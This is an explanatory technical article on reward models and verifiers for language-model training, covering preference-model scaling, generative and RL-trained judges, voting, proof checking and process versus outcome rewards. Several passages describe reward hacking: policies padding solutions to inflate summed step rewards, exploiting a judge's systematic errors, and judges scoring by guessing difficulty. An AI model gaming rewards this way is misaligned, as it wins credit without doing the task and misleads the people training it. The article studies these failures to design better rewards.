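- **Objective tests** have a checkable answer, as in maths, coding and factual questions. The 1.5-billion model improved on none of the six. The 7-billion model improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones. Only the 72-billion model improved on all six.
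- **Subjective tests** record which answer a person, or GPT-4 standing in for one, liked better. The loss soon stopped falling or began to rise, and the 72-billion model did no better than the 7-billion one.

Loss also penalises misplaced confidence, so accuracy can change even when loss stays flat. But accuracy showed a similar pattern when Wang, Lin and colleagues trained models with 7 and 72 billion parameters on a separate set of 800,000 comparisons, without the forum data. The larger model was 11 points better at picking correct answers to difficult knowledge questions (79.0% against 68.0%), but only about 2 points better at predicting Chatbot Arena votes (68.1% against 66.2%).

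*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces POLAR, a method for training reward models without large amounts of preference data. POLAR first trains a reward model to recognise whether the same language model wrote two answers. Each training example has two answers from one model and one from another, and the reward model learns to give the matching pair a higher score than a mismatched pair. This stage needs no human labels. A second, smaller stage uses human rankings of three answers. The best answer serves as a reference, and the reward model learns to score the second-best as closer to it than the worst. After training, POLAR still needs a reference answer to score other answers.

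In five models of 50 million to 1 billion parameters, the loss on the first task followed a power law in the number of parameters $N$:

$$L = 0.9\,N^{-0.0425}$$

A tenfold larger model therefore has a loss about 9% lower. This loss measures how well the model tells language models apart, and a lower loss did not consistently mean better predictions of human preferences. POLAR models with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters performed similarly on preference tests, although the larger one trained better policies. Reward models that skipped the first stage were also competitive on those tests.

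POLAR's 7-billion-parameter model beat a fine-tuned 72-billion-parameter WorldPM by an average of 5.8 points on preference tests. The format probably helped POLAR, because each test included the top-ranked answer as a reference and the task was to pick the better of the next two, which is almost exactly what POLAR is trained to do in its second stage. Dou and colleagues tested the other models with and without the reference and reported the better result, but those models had not been trained to use one.

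### Why subjective accuracy may stop improving

**Style.** Wang, Lin and colleagues found that their models relied heavily on length early in training. The models were right on 82% of comparisons in which forum users had preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% of those in which users had preferred the shorter one. Accuracy on comparisons won by the shorter answer then rose slowly, while accuracy on the others held steady. Larger models also relied less on length and formatting. If the people or models whose judgments set the correct answers on a subjective test favor those features, a reward model can score lower on that test as its judgment improves.

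To test this, the researchers compared the reward scores with the recorded preferences after adjusting for differences in length and formatting. With the adjustment, the 72-billion-parameter model did beat the 7-billion one on Chatbot Arena votes, but more training data still didn't help. On a test set labelled by trained annotators under strict guidelines, where the loss had also not fallen with more data, the adjustment made little difference. Preference for style therefore explains only part of the plateau.

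**Disagreement.** People often disagree about which answer is better. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, cite agreement of only about 63% between annotators on a well-known dataset of helpful and harmless answers. This limits the accuracy of any reward model, however large. Suppose that a share $q$ of annotators takes the majority view on every comparison. Two annotators then agree with probability

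$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

which is 63% when $q$ is about 75.5%. A reward model that always predicted the majority view would match a single annotator's label only 75.5% of the time. If annotators were instead unanimous on some comparisons and evenly split on the rest, the limit would be 63%. Wang, He and colleagues propose a reward model that outputs a range of plausible scores instead of one number, so that it can represent a divided opinion. That preserves information about the disagreement but cannot remove it.

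Disagreement alone probably does not explain why WorldPM stopped improving. Its best 72-billion-parameter version reached 68.9% on the Chatbot Arena votes, while the best Skywork model in the first table, with only 8 billion parameters, reached 77.3%. The two teams scored the test slightly differently, but the gap suggests that WorldPM still had room to improve. Forum voters may simply have different tastes from chatbot users.

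Results on creative writing are similar. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) matched pairs of stories, poems and other texts for grammar, factual accuracy and length, so they differed mainly in creativity and style. Four scalar reward models averaged 52.7% accuracy, barely better than guessing. On the Chinese texts, a 27-billion-parameter model scored 51.2% and an 8-billion-parameter model 52.0%. The English results are less reliable, because the published figures for the 27-billion model are almost identical to those for an unrelated 7-billion model. Some reward models that reason before judging did much better. None of the four scalar models had been trained specifically for creative writing, and *LitBench* (2025) found that such training mattered more than parameter count.

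### The best current scores

The original RewardBench no longer separates strong models well. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes scores on it as close to saturation, and Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that gains from about 80% to over 90% did not reliably carry over to newer benchmarks. The table therefore uses RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench to compare the scalar models with a judge from *Skill-RM* (2026). JudgeBench tests whether a model can pick the correct answer to difficult questions.

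| Model | Type | Parameters (billions) | Date | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1) | scalar | 8 | July 2025 | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1), experimental | scalar | 8 | July 2025 | 86.5 | 96.0 | 83.4 |
| Skill-RM (Qwen3.5) | AI judge | 27 | June 2026 | 85.0 | 91.5 | 82.1 |

The experimental Skywork model was also trained on comparisons from the 14 million that the team had discarded, with the preferred and rejected answers swapped. It has the same number of parameters as the standard version, so its higher scores also come from data. Skill-RM's judge beats the standard version on two of the three benchmarks but doesn't beat the experimental version on any of them.

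## What does a verifier gain by reasoning before it judges?

A scalar reward model scores an answer in a single pass, so it has to spot any mistake without writing out any working. A generative verifier can write out the calculations that would reveal the mistake before judging. This makes it much more accurate on problems with a definite answer, but helps less with ordinary conversation or safety. Developers can also sample several judgments of the same answer and combine them, though the benefit usually levels off within a few dozen samples.

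### From a written check to a score

*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a man who cancels a 60-dollar cable package. He subscribes to one streaming service for 10 dollars a month and to two more that cost 10 dollars each, with 20% off the pair. A model's solution priced the pair at 8 dollars instead of 16, and so put his saving at 42 dollars instead of 34. A scalar verifier scored this solution 0.999 out of 1. A generative verifier worked out the price of the pair, found the mistake and scored the solution 0.0015.

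The generative verifier produces its score in five steps:

1. It receives the problem, the solution and an instruction to verify step by step.
2. It writes a check that goes through the solution and recalculates where necessary.
3. The system adds a question after the check, asking whether the answer is correct, yes or no.
4. The system reads off the probability that the model gives to "Yes" as the next token.
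5. The system repeats the process with newly sampled checks and averages the probabilities.

With $K$ sampled checks $v_1, \dots, v_K$, the score of answer $y$ to problem $x$ is

$$r(x, y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, v_i)$$

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues normally used 32 checks. A probability carries more information than a yes or no. Two answers that both pass might score 0.97 and 0.71, so best-of-n can rank them and GRPO can learn from the difference. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) uses a verifier's confidence as the reward. Splitting the task into parts also gives a graded score. In *OmniVerifier-C1*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier for generated images to turn each prompt into sub-questions and report the share that the image satisfies. It scored 0.684 on a test of visual judgment, against 0.672 for the best version trained to give a single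 true-or-false verdict.

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues trained their verifier on example checks that Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote while seeing a correct solution. They kept only the checks that reached the right verdict. The correct solution matters because filtering by verdict alone lets many poor checks through, since a badly reasoned check still has an even chance of ending in the right yes or no. The verifier learned by ordinary next-token prediction to write similar checks without seeing a correct solution.

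On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Gemini 1.0 Pro solved 73% with one attempt and 93.4% when a 9-billion-parameter generative verifier picked the best of several solutions. Although trained only on grade-school problems, the verifier also helped on competition maths, where it matched a scalar verifier's best-of-32 result with 6.4 times fewer solutions. Most of the gain came from the reasoning and little from expressing the score as a word, since a version that answered yes or no without reasoning first did about as well as a scalar verifier or slightly better.

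In *Generative Reward Models* (2024), Mahan and colleagues used a judge that compares two answers, sampled its verdict several times, and took the majority. Liu, Wang and colleagues point out in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) that such votes can miss small differences in quality because they record only which answer won.

### Training the judge by reinforcement learning

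A verifier that learns by imitation depends on the quality of its example checks. In 2025 several groups trained judges by reinforcement learning instead. The judge is the policy being trained, and its reward depends on whether its verdict matches a known label, so any set of labelled comparisons can be used for training. The method in *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) needs no examples of reasoning. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) turned both checkable and open-ended prompts into judging tasks with a known right verdict. Their judges learned to outline criteria, write their own reference answers for comparison, and recheck whether an answer was correct.

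Liu, Wang and colleagues built a judge called DeepSeek-GRM on a 27-billion-parameter model. For each prompt it writes a set of principles, then a critique of the answers, then a score from 1 to 10 for each answer. During reinforcement learning it received a reward of +1 if the answer labelled best got the highest score and −1 otherwise. Without the principles, its average accuracy over four benchmarks fell from 69.9% to 67.5%. Training also needed a large KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.08, because with too small a penalty the judge's accuracy tended to collapse on some types of prompt, such as chat.

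The judges in *RM-R1* (2025) write a rubric before they evaluate the answers. The table gives their accuracy on RM-Bench, whose hard comparisons pair a plain correct answer with a more elaborate wrong one. Half of the judges started from ordinary Qwen chat models, and half from Qwen models that had learned to reason at length by imitating DeepSeek-R1.

| Starting model | Parameters (billions) | Chat | Maths | Hard comparisons | Average |
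|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 7 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 59.7 | 70.2 |
| Reasoning model | 7 | 64.0 | 83.9 | 68.1 | 72.4 |
| Chat model | 14 | 75.6 | 75.4 | 68.8 | 76.1 |
| Reasoning model | 14 | 71.8 | 90.5 | 74.4 | 81.5 |
| Chat model | 32 | 75.3 | 80.2 | 70.4 | 79.1 |
| Reasoning model | 32 | 74.2 | 91.8 | 76.7 | 83.9 |

At every size, starting from a reasoning model raised the judge's maths score by 12 to 17 points and lowered its chat score by 1 to 4. The 14-billion-parameter judge that started from a reasoning model also beat the 32-billion one that did not. Liu, Wang and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they used DeepSeek-R1 as a judge on a sample of RewardBench. It scored 95.6% on the reasoning questions and 73.3% on safety, compared with 83.8% and 88.0% for their own judge. The scalar model Skywork-Reward-V2, which has 8 billion parameters and writes no reasoning, still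 has a higher RM-Bench average than all six of these judges.

The largest reported gain from this kind of training is in competition maths. In *Heimdall*, Shi and Jin (2025) trained a reasoning model to judge whether a solution's final answer was correct, with a reward of +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. Its accuracy on solutions to AIME 2024 problems rose from 62.5% to 94.5%. OpenAI's o1-mini, which had no such training, scored 80.9%. Accuracy rose quickly at first, without a steady change in reasoning length. Later the reasoning grew steadily longer while accuracy rose slowly, which Shi and Jin attribute to the hardest training examples.

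They sampled 16 solutions to each training problem and dropped any problem where all 16 were right or all 16 were wrong. With those problems included, a judge can earn rewards by guessing how hard the problem is, without looking for errors in the solution. Accuracy was lower when they kept those problems.

### More samples or a larger model

To combine several judgments, DeepSeek-GRM adds up each answer's scores. This averages out some errors and makes the scale finer, because 32 scores from 1 to 10 can give any total from 32 to 320. Liu, Wang and colleagues also trained a second, scalar model, called a meta reward model, to predict whether a critique has reached the right verdict. It discards the lowest-rated half of the critiques before the scores are added. The table shows average accuracy over the four benchmarks.

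| Judgments sampled | All scores added | Better half added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9 | – |
| 8 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| 32 | 71.0 | 72.8 |

The first eight samples bring most of the gain, and the next 24 add less than a point. The starting figure also makes the gain from voting look larger, because it comes from random sampling, which voting needs to produce varied judgments. When the same judge always picked its most probable next token, a single judgment scored 69.9%. Compared with that score, 32 votes add 1.1 points, or 2.9 with the filter.

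Scalar models trained on the same comparisons were still better than DeepSeek-GRM at picking correct answers to checkable questions. The best scalar model scored 66.7% on a benchmark of these questions, while DeepSeek-GRM scored 60.4% with 32 votes and 63.2% with the filter. DeepSeek-GRM scored 91.6% when it could see a reference answer, so its main difficulty was working out the right answer itself.

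Liu, Wang and colleagues then used RewardBench to compare sampling more judgments with using a larger model. Their 27-billion-parameter judge scored 86.0% with one judgment, 88.5% with 32 judgments, and 89.8% with eight judgments and the filter. A judge built on the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 scored 88.4% with one judgment. They conclude that sampling more judgments can beat using a larger model. However, the larger judge had less training data and no reinforcement learning, so the comparison favours the smaller one.

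Drawing the extra samples also takes more computation than running the larger model once. DeepSeek-V3 activates only about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, according to its technical report. If the judgments are equally long, 32 from the 27-billion-parameter model take about 23 times as much computation as one from the larger model, and eight take about six times as much. But the smaller judge needs far less memory, and because its samples can run in parallel, the wait need not be much longer.

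### Why votes stop helping

Voting helps only with errors that differ from one sample to the next. Suppose one judge has a 70% chance of being right on every item, independently for each sample. Another has an 85% chance on four fifths of the items and a 10% chance on the rest, which also averages 70%. The table shows how often the majority verdict is right.

| Votes | Same accuracy on every item | Accuracy of 85% on most items, 10% on the rest |
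|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 78% |
| 15 | 95% | 80% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 80% |

With enough votes, the majority is right on every item that a judge gets right more than half the time, and wrong on every item that it gets right less than half the time. The second judge can therefore never exceed 80%. Voting makes it worse on its bad items, where a single judgment is right 10% of the time but the majority of five is right less than 1% of the time. Voting removes random errors but leaves the systematic ones, which a policy can learn to exploit.

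Heimdall's measured limits fit this account. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 94.5% to 97.5% as the number of votes grew from 2 to 64, and on AIME 2025 it levelled off at 96.0%. Shi and Jin attribute the remaining errors to biases in the model that more samples cannot remove. These errors were not limited to hard problems. Heimdall misjudged 17 of 64 solutions to one problem that the solver got right 67% of the time.

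Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, found that the benefit of more judgments levelled off at about 20 to 32 per proof. Averaging the judgments of different models generally did no better than the best single model, perhaps because the models share errors or because the weaker ones dilute the strongest. The exception was a small model trained on proofs from the same source as the test. They also had GPT-5 judge 48 flawed proofs of two hard olympiad problems, and it accepted seven. Taking a majority of five votes didn't fix this, nor did including a correct solution in the prompt. This error rate matters most when correct proofs are rare. If two proofs in 50 were correct and the judge accepted both, it would also accept about seven of the other 48, so most of the proofs it accepted would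 be wrong.

### Judging mathematical proofs

A proof can fail at any step, so checking the final answer is not enough. Mahdavi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge on about 3,000 proofs with human verdicts. They tested it on 204 olympiad-level proofs and on solutions to 19 hard problems with known final answers. Half of those solutions end in the right answer. In the table, precision is the percentage of accepted solutions that are correct, and recall is the percentage of correct solutions that the judge accepts. Each verdict is the majority vote of five judgments.

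| Judge | Proofs, precision | Proofs, recall | Final answers, precision | Final answers, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 22.9 | 100.0 | 60.4 | 67.4 |
| Ordinary prompt, after reinforcement learning | 54.0 | 94.6 | 62.6 | 17.2 |
| Strict prompt, no training | 57.6 | 87.1 | 64.9 | 15.5 |

Training more than doubled precision on proofs. On final answers, precision rose by only about two points, which is within the random variation between runs, while recall fell by three quarters. Some of that fall may be justified, since a strict judge should reject a right answer that rests on a bad argument. But more than a third of the solutions that the trained judge accepted had wrong final answers, so they were certainly flawed. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that the judge learned to notice missing justifications and became better calibrated, without getting better at checking the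 mathematics. The last row supports this, because a stricter prompt had much the same effect without training.

Heimdall, by contrast, became much better at judging final answers, and the training data may explain the difference. Shi and Jin had removed the problems that let a judge succeed by guessing difficulty, but the human-labelled proofs still contained similar shortcuts. On the test set of human-labelled proofs, a rule that rejected every proof for a problem mentioning a triangle, and otherwise accepted only proofs containing a row of three dashes, was right 65% of the time. It worked because language models often fail at geometry and the models that wrote the most correct proofs used dashes to separate sections. A small classifier that read only a numerical summary of each proof's text was right 75% of the time, compared with 71% for Claude Sonnet 4. Mahdavi and colleagues think better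 results would require harder training proofs and longer training.

They also studied how to pick the best of many proofs. Their method first runs a knockout tournament, in which the judge compares two proofs at a time, until 16 remain, and then judges each of those 32 times. With 256 candidates, this takes 752 calls to the judge, compared with 32,640 for comparing every pair and 8,192 for judging every proof 32 times. The model they used, GPT-OSS-120B, wrote about 17,000 tokens per judgment on their olympiad proofs, so the final judgments alone would use more than eight million tokens per problem. On one problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad that was at the edge of the model's ability, the method picked a correct proof half of the time, while a tournament without the final judging never did.

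### Rejecting a proof when any check finds a fault

When Mahdavi and colleagues read the sampled judgments, they noticed that at least one often identified the mistake even when the majority missed it. Asking GPT-OSS-120B to choose the best of its own judgments raised its precision on proofs from 46.3% to 54.5% but lowered its recall from 99.2% to 91.2%.

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, go further and reject a proof as soon as any check finds a fault. (Shi and Jin use the same name for a different method, which chooses among candidate answers.) If one check finds a certain flaw with probability $p$, and the checks are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ checks finds it is

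$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each check has a $p = 0.1$ chance of finding the flaw, a majority vote is nearly useless, but at least one of 12 checks finds it 72% of the time. However, a sound proof must then pass every check. If each check raises a false objection 2% of the time, a sound proof passes all 12 checks 78% of the time. At 5%, that falls to 54%. Pessimism therefore suits judges that often miss flaws but rarely raise false objections.

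Huang, Tang and colleagues found that on a set of human-graded olympiad proofs, adding samples barely changed performance under majority voting but kept improving it under the pessimistic rule. Checking at increasing levels of detail worked better still. The judge reads the whole proof, then concentrates on each half, then on each quarter, and stops once it finds a fault. With up to seven such checks, GPT-5-mini caught 84% of flawed proofs, up from about 68% with a single reading, but it accepted 86% of sound proofs, down from 92%. For the same number of tokens, this method also worked better than having the model reason for longer in one check.

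Some of the apparent loss came from mistakes in the human grading. The researchers read 20 proofs that GPT-5 had rejected but the graders had marked correct. Nine contained a serious error that the graders had missed, nine had small slips, and GPT-5's objections to the other two were baseless. For a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, 18 of 20 objections were baseless. A weaker judge therefore gains less from pessimism than its improved detection rate suggests. Benchmarks with such grading errors can no longer measure the strongest judges accurately.

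### Giving the verifier tools

A judge can make arithmetic errors in its written reasoning, and if it follows a plausible solution line by line, it may repeat the solution's mistakes. *AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems. Its verifier works through a solution forwards, testing whether each step follows from the one before, and backwards, testing whether the final answer meets the conditions in the problem. In both directions it plans which steps to check, then runs Python code for the calculations before giving a verdict. The researchers collected 15,000 examples of these checks that reached the right verdict and trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to imitate them. They then trained it further with GRPO on another 50,000 examples.

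The table shows the percentage of problems solved when each verifier picked one of 128 candidate solutions. Gaokao 2023 consists of questions from China's university entrance exam.

| Verifier | Parameters (billions) | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Gaokao 2023 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, scalar | 8 | 87.6 | 53.8 | 39.7 | 36.7 |
| INF-ORM, scalar | 70 | 91.5 | 55.4 | 44.4 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3, reasoning in text only | 4 | 92.2 | 72.4 | 51.9 | 36.7 |
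| Qwen3, AgentV-RL | 4 | 93.3 | 79.0 | 57.4 | 53.3 |

Skywork V2 is among the best scalar models on benchmarks of paired answers, but picking a correct solution out of 128 is harder, because the model fails if it scores even one wrong solution above all the correct ones. On MATH-500 the new verifier leads the 70-billion-parameter scalar model by 23.6 points. A Qwen3 model of the verifier's size, reasoning only in text, already leads the scalar model by 17 points. The other 6.6 come from the tools, the two-way checks and the extra training combined. The gain over text-only reasoning is largest on AIME, though that is only five more of its 30 problems solved, and it is about one point on the easy GSM8K problems. The new verifier also gained more from extra candidates. Going from 32 to 128 raised its MATH-500 score from 73.8% to 79.0% and the 70-billion-parameter scalar model's by less than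 a point.

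## Is it better to score each step or only the result?

Scoring each step is better for finding mistakes, but the case for training policies on step scores is weaker. In maths experiments on policies of up to 7 billion parameters, adding step rewards to an exact check of the final answer usually raised accuracy by a few points. DeepSeek tried process reward models while developing a much larger policy and concluded that they were not worth the extra computation.

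### One solution, scored both ways

Suppose a box holds 40 dark and 24 milk chocolates, and 16 of them contain nuts. Asked what fraction contain nuts, a policy writes:

1. The box holds 40 + 24 = 64 chocolates.
2. The fraction with nuts is 16/64.
3. Cancelling the 6 on the top with the 6 on the bottom leaves 1/4.
4. The answer is 1/4.

The answer is right, but step 3 is wrong. The same trick would also turn 13/34, which is about 0.38, into 1/4. The outcome reward is 1, the same as for a sound solution. A process reward model might give the four steps 0.98, 0.97, 0.04 and 0.95. Developers often combine these into one score for the solution by multiplying them or taking the lowest, and both give about 0.04 here.

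Solutions that reach the correct answer despite a wrong step are common on hard problems. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, sampled solutions from a 7-billion-parameter maths model and checked by hand those with correct answers. They found a wrong step in 5.1% of those for GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and in 43.4% of those for Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. An outcome reward reinforces these flawed solutions. It also penalises sound steps, because a rollout with nine sound steps and a mistake in the tenth gets a reward of 0, and GRPO then makes all ten steps less likely.

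### Where step labels come from

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected 800,000 human labels on the steps of solutions to competition problems. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, a reward model trained on these labels significantly outperformed one trained only on final answers. Researchers still use the dataset, PRM800K, but few could afford to collect that many labels again each time their policy changes.

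**Completions.** A method called Math-Shepherd replaces the people with sampling. To label a step, a model finishes the solution $K$ times from that point, and the label is the share of completions that reach the known answer:

$$v_t = \frac{\text{completions from step } t \text{ that end correctly}}{K}$$

Many developers simplify this to a yes or no by counting a step as correct if at least one completion succeeds. At eight completions per step, labelling a seven-step solution takes 56 completions.

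In the chocolate problem, a model that continues from "leaves 1/4" will almost always reach the right answer, so this method labels step 3 as correct. It measures how likely the model is to succeed from that point, which is different from whether the step is valid. It can also label a valid step as incorrect when the problem is so hard that none of the model's continuations reach the right answer.

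**Log-probability ratios.** *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) avoids both people and extra sampling. Developers train a language model $\pi_\phi$ to predict whether whole answers are correct, but define its score for an answer as a log-ratio between the answer's probability under $\pi_\phi$ and under a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the score splits into one reward per token:

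$$r_\phi(y_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is everything before token $y_t$, including the prompt, and $\beta$ sets the scale. With $\beta = 0.05$, a token that is twice as probable under $\pi_\phi$ as under the reference model earns about 0.035. The paper proves that the running total of these rewards after any token equals a kind of average of the final score over all the ways the reference model could finish the answer, with extra weight on the best endings. The total therefore estimates much the same thing as sampling completions would, without having to sample any. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) objects that the model has to score partial answers, although its training directly tests only its scores for whole ones.

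*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan et al., 2025) introduces PRIME, a reinforcement learning method based on these rewards. Updating $\pi_\phi$ requires only outcome labels, so PRIME can retrain it on the policy's latest rollouts at every training step.

### Two setbacks in 2025

*DeepSeek-R1* lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts, for three reasons. First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to decide whether a step is correct, because automated labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Long reasoning makes this harder because, as Cui and colleagues point out, a wrong step can help if the policy notices the contradiction and learns from it. Third, DeepSeek's engineers expected policies to exploit a process reward model, as they would any other neural reward model, and retraining it takes more resources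 and complicates the pipeline. The engineers still found process reward models good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search, and they did not claim that these models could never work for training.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists process reward models as harder to hack than outcome reward models. That may be true when both are learned models, but DeepSeek's alternative to a process reward model was an exact check of the answer.

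The other setback concerned labels from completions. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team trained process reward models on labels from three sources and tested the models on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or conclude that there is none. The benchmark's F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on faulty and on sound solutions, so a model that marks every solution correct scores zero. The table shows each model's F1 score, the share of solutions with a right answer but faulty reasoning that it caught, and its accuracy when picking the best of eight solutions.

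| Source of labels | Training examples | ProcessBench F1 | Right answer, faulty reasoning caught | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completions | 860,000 | 40.1 | 22.2 | 65.9 |
| AI judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 26.2 | 65.3 |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 38.2 | 64.9 |

Human labels gave the best error detection with less than a third of the data. The ranking reverses on best-of-8, which counts only the final answer, so a model loses points for rejecting a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning, like the one about chocolates. All three did worse than taking the most common of the eight answers, which scored 66.2. Best-of-n results are therefore poor evidence that a process reward model checks the reasoning steps.

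Zhang, Zheng and colleagues improved the labels by keeping only solutions for which the completions and an AI judge agreed on where the first error was. This filtering cut the data from 3 million examples to 1.5 million and raised F1 from 40.2 to 66.5. Their final models scored 73.5 with 7 billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion, so making the model about ten times larger added far less than the filtering.

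### Step checkers that reason

These process reward models score each step without writing anything out. They need far fewer labels if they reason first. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model check solutions from PRM800K step by step. They kept 1,000 checks whose verdicts matched the human labels on every step, which used about 8,000 labels in all, and trained smaller reasoning models to imitate them. The resulting 14-billion-parameter checker, ThinkPRM, beat a non-reasoning checker trained from the same base model on 712,000 labels by up to 8 points of F1 on ProcessBench. Outside maths, it beat that checker by 8 points on physics questions and 4.5 on code.

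The human labels still mattered. When Khalifa and colleagues selected checks only by whether they judged the final answer correctly, the checker did substantially worse, even though it trained on almost twice as many examples. The training also fixed faults in the reasoning models, which without it often looped, ran out of tokens or tried to solve the problem themselves.

Using more computation for checking also helped. Averaging four checks improved a 1.5-billion-parameter ThinkPRM by more than 5 points when it guided a search on MATH-500. Prompting the 14-billion-parameter version to recheck its own work helped too, whereas an untrained judge built on the same model got worse beyond 16,000 tokens. For the same number of tokens, separate checks did about as well as one longer check, or slightly better. ThinkPRM's scores cluster near 0 and 1, and once it marks one step as wrong, it becomes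 more likely to mark later steps as wrong. Both weaknesses could matter in training.

GenPRM (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reasons about each step and also runs Python code to check it. Its labels come from completions but depend on progress, so a step counts as good if the success rate after it is at least 80% of the rate before it. This rule alone would miss the false cancellation, which leaves the success rate high, so Zhao and colleagues also discarded every solution on which an AI judge disagreed with any label, leaving 23,000 examples. The table gives F1 on ProcessBench.

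| Model | Parameters (billions) | One check | Eight checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenPRM | 1.5 | 57.3 | 63.4 |
| GenPRM | 7 | 75.2 | 80.5 |
| GenPRM | 32 | 77.6 | 82.6 |
| Same data, no reasoning | 7 | 60.0 | – |
| Qwen team's model, no reasoning | 72 | 78.3 | – |

Eight checks by the 7-billion-parameter model beat one check by the 32-billion-parameter model, though they take about 1.75 times as much computation if the checks are equally long. Most of the benefit comes from the reasoning. With eight checks, a version trained to reason without code scored 78.8, so code added less than two points.

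However, QwQ-32B, the general reasoning model that wrote GenPRM's training examples, scored 83.7 when it was just prompted to find the error. Training on step labels therefore seems most useful for making small checkers that take little compute to run. Khalifa and colleagues, like Zhao and colleagues, tested their checkers only on selecting, searching for and revising answers, so their results don't show how well the checkers would hold up if a policy were trained against them.

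### How step scores enter training

With only an outcome reward, GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. Step rewards let the advantage vary along the rollout, usually by crediting each token with the rewards that follow it. PRIME adds this credit to the ordinary outcome term:

$$A_t = \sum_{s=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,s-t}\big(r_\phi(y_s) - b_\phi\big) + \big(r_o - b_o\big)$$

Here $r_o$ is the outcome reward, $T$ is the last token, and $\gamma$, which is at most 1, can reduce the weight of distant rewards. The baselines $b_\phi$ and $b_o$ are averages over the other rollouts for the same prompt.

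Adding up step scores can reward padding. If each step earns between 0 and 1, a perfect four-step solution earns at most 4, but restating every line could raise the total to 8. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, adds that summing accumulates the reward model's errors and lets the policy exploit any step the reward model overrates. Averaging the scores doesn't remove the incentive to pad. If one of four steps scores 0 and the rest score 1, the average is 0.75, and adding four trivially true lines raises it to 0.875.

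*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) reports padding even with an exact check of each step. A 0.5-billion-parameter model was trained on GSM8K and rewarded for the share of its steps that matched the calculations in a reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. Accuracy reached 63.7%, against 53.8% with an outcome reward. But on a sample of 45 questions, the solutions differed from the reference length by an average of 6.5 steps, against 3.6 with the outcome reward. Only 22% were logically well formed, against 40%. A reward weighted 90% on steps and 10% on the outcome gave 61.1% accuracy and raised the well-formed share to 60%.

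Researchers have tried several remedies:

- **Use the lowest score.** Cheng, Li and colleagues developed PURE, which credits a step with the lowest later reward instead of the sum. Extra steps can then never raise the total.
- **Reward only changes.** In potential-based shaping, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends, each step earns $\Phi_{\text{after}} - \Phi_{\text{before}}$, where $\Phi$ measures how good the position is. If $\Phi$ is zero at the end of every answer, these rewards add up to the same total for every answer to a prompt, so padding gains nothing and the best policy stays the same.
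- **Limit credit in failed rollouts.** *Incentivizing In-depth Reasoning over Long Contexts with Process Advantage Shaping* (2026) reduces the penalty on valid steps in a failed rollout but never makes it a positive reward.

PRIME is partly protected against padding because, before the baseline is subtracted and with $\gamma = 1$, its token rewards add up to the reward model's score for the whole answer. Padding therefore raises the total only if it makes the answer look more likely to be correct. Cui and colleagues also tried using the running total of these rewards only as a baseline, which amounts to potential-based shaping, but this worked much worse than using the token rewards directly.

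### Where step rewards have beaten outcome rewards

Three experiments compare the two kinds of reward using the same starting model. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K for the first, average accuracy on five maths benchmarks for the second, and average accuracy on seven maths and coding benchmarks for the third.

| Experiment | Policy (billions) | Outcome only | Steps only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
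| Palandye and colleagues | 0.5 | 53.8 | 63.7 | 61.1 |
| Cheng and colleagues (PURE) | 7 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Cui and colleagues (PRIME) | 7 | 36.9 | – | 41.0 |

The first result is partly due to extra information, because the step reward used full reference solutions and the outcome reward used only their final answers. The balance also mattered, since a mix with one-tenth step reward scored 49.3, below the outcome reward alone. Cheng and colleagues report 49.3 for step rewards alone, but the five benchmark scores they give average 48.3. Their gain from combining the rewards comes almost entirely from one benchmark, where accuracy was 82.5% with both rewards and 60.0% with the outcome reward alone. On the other four, the average gain was only 0.6 points.

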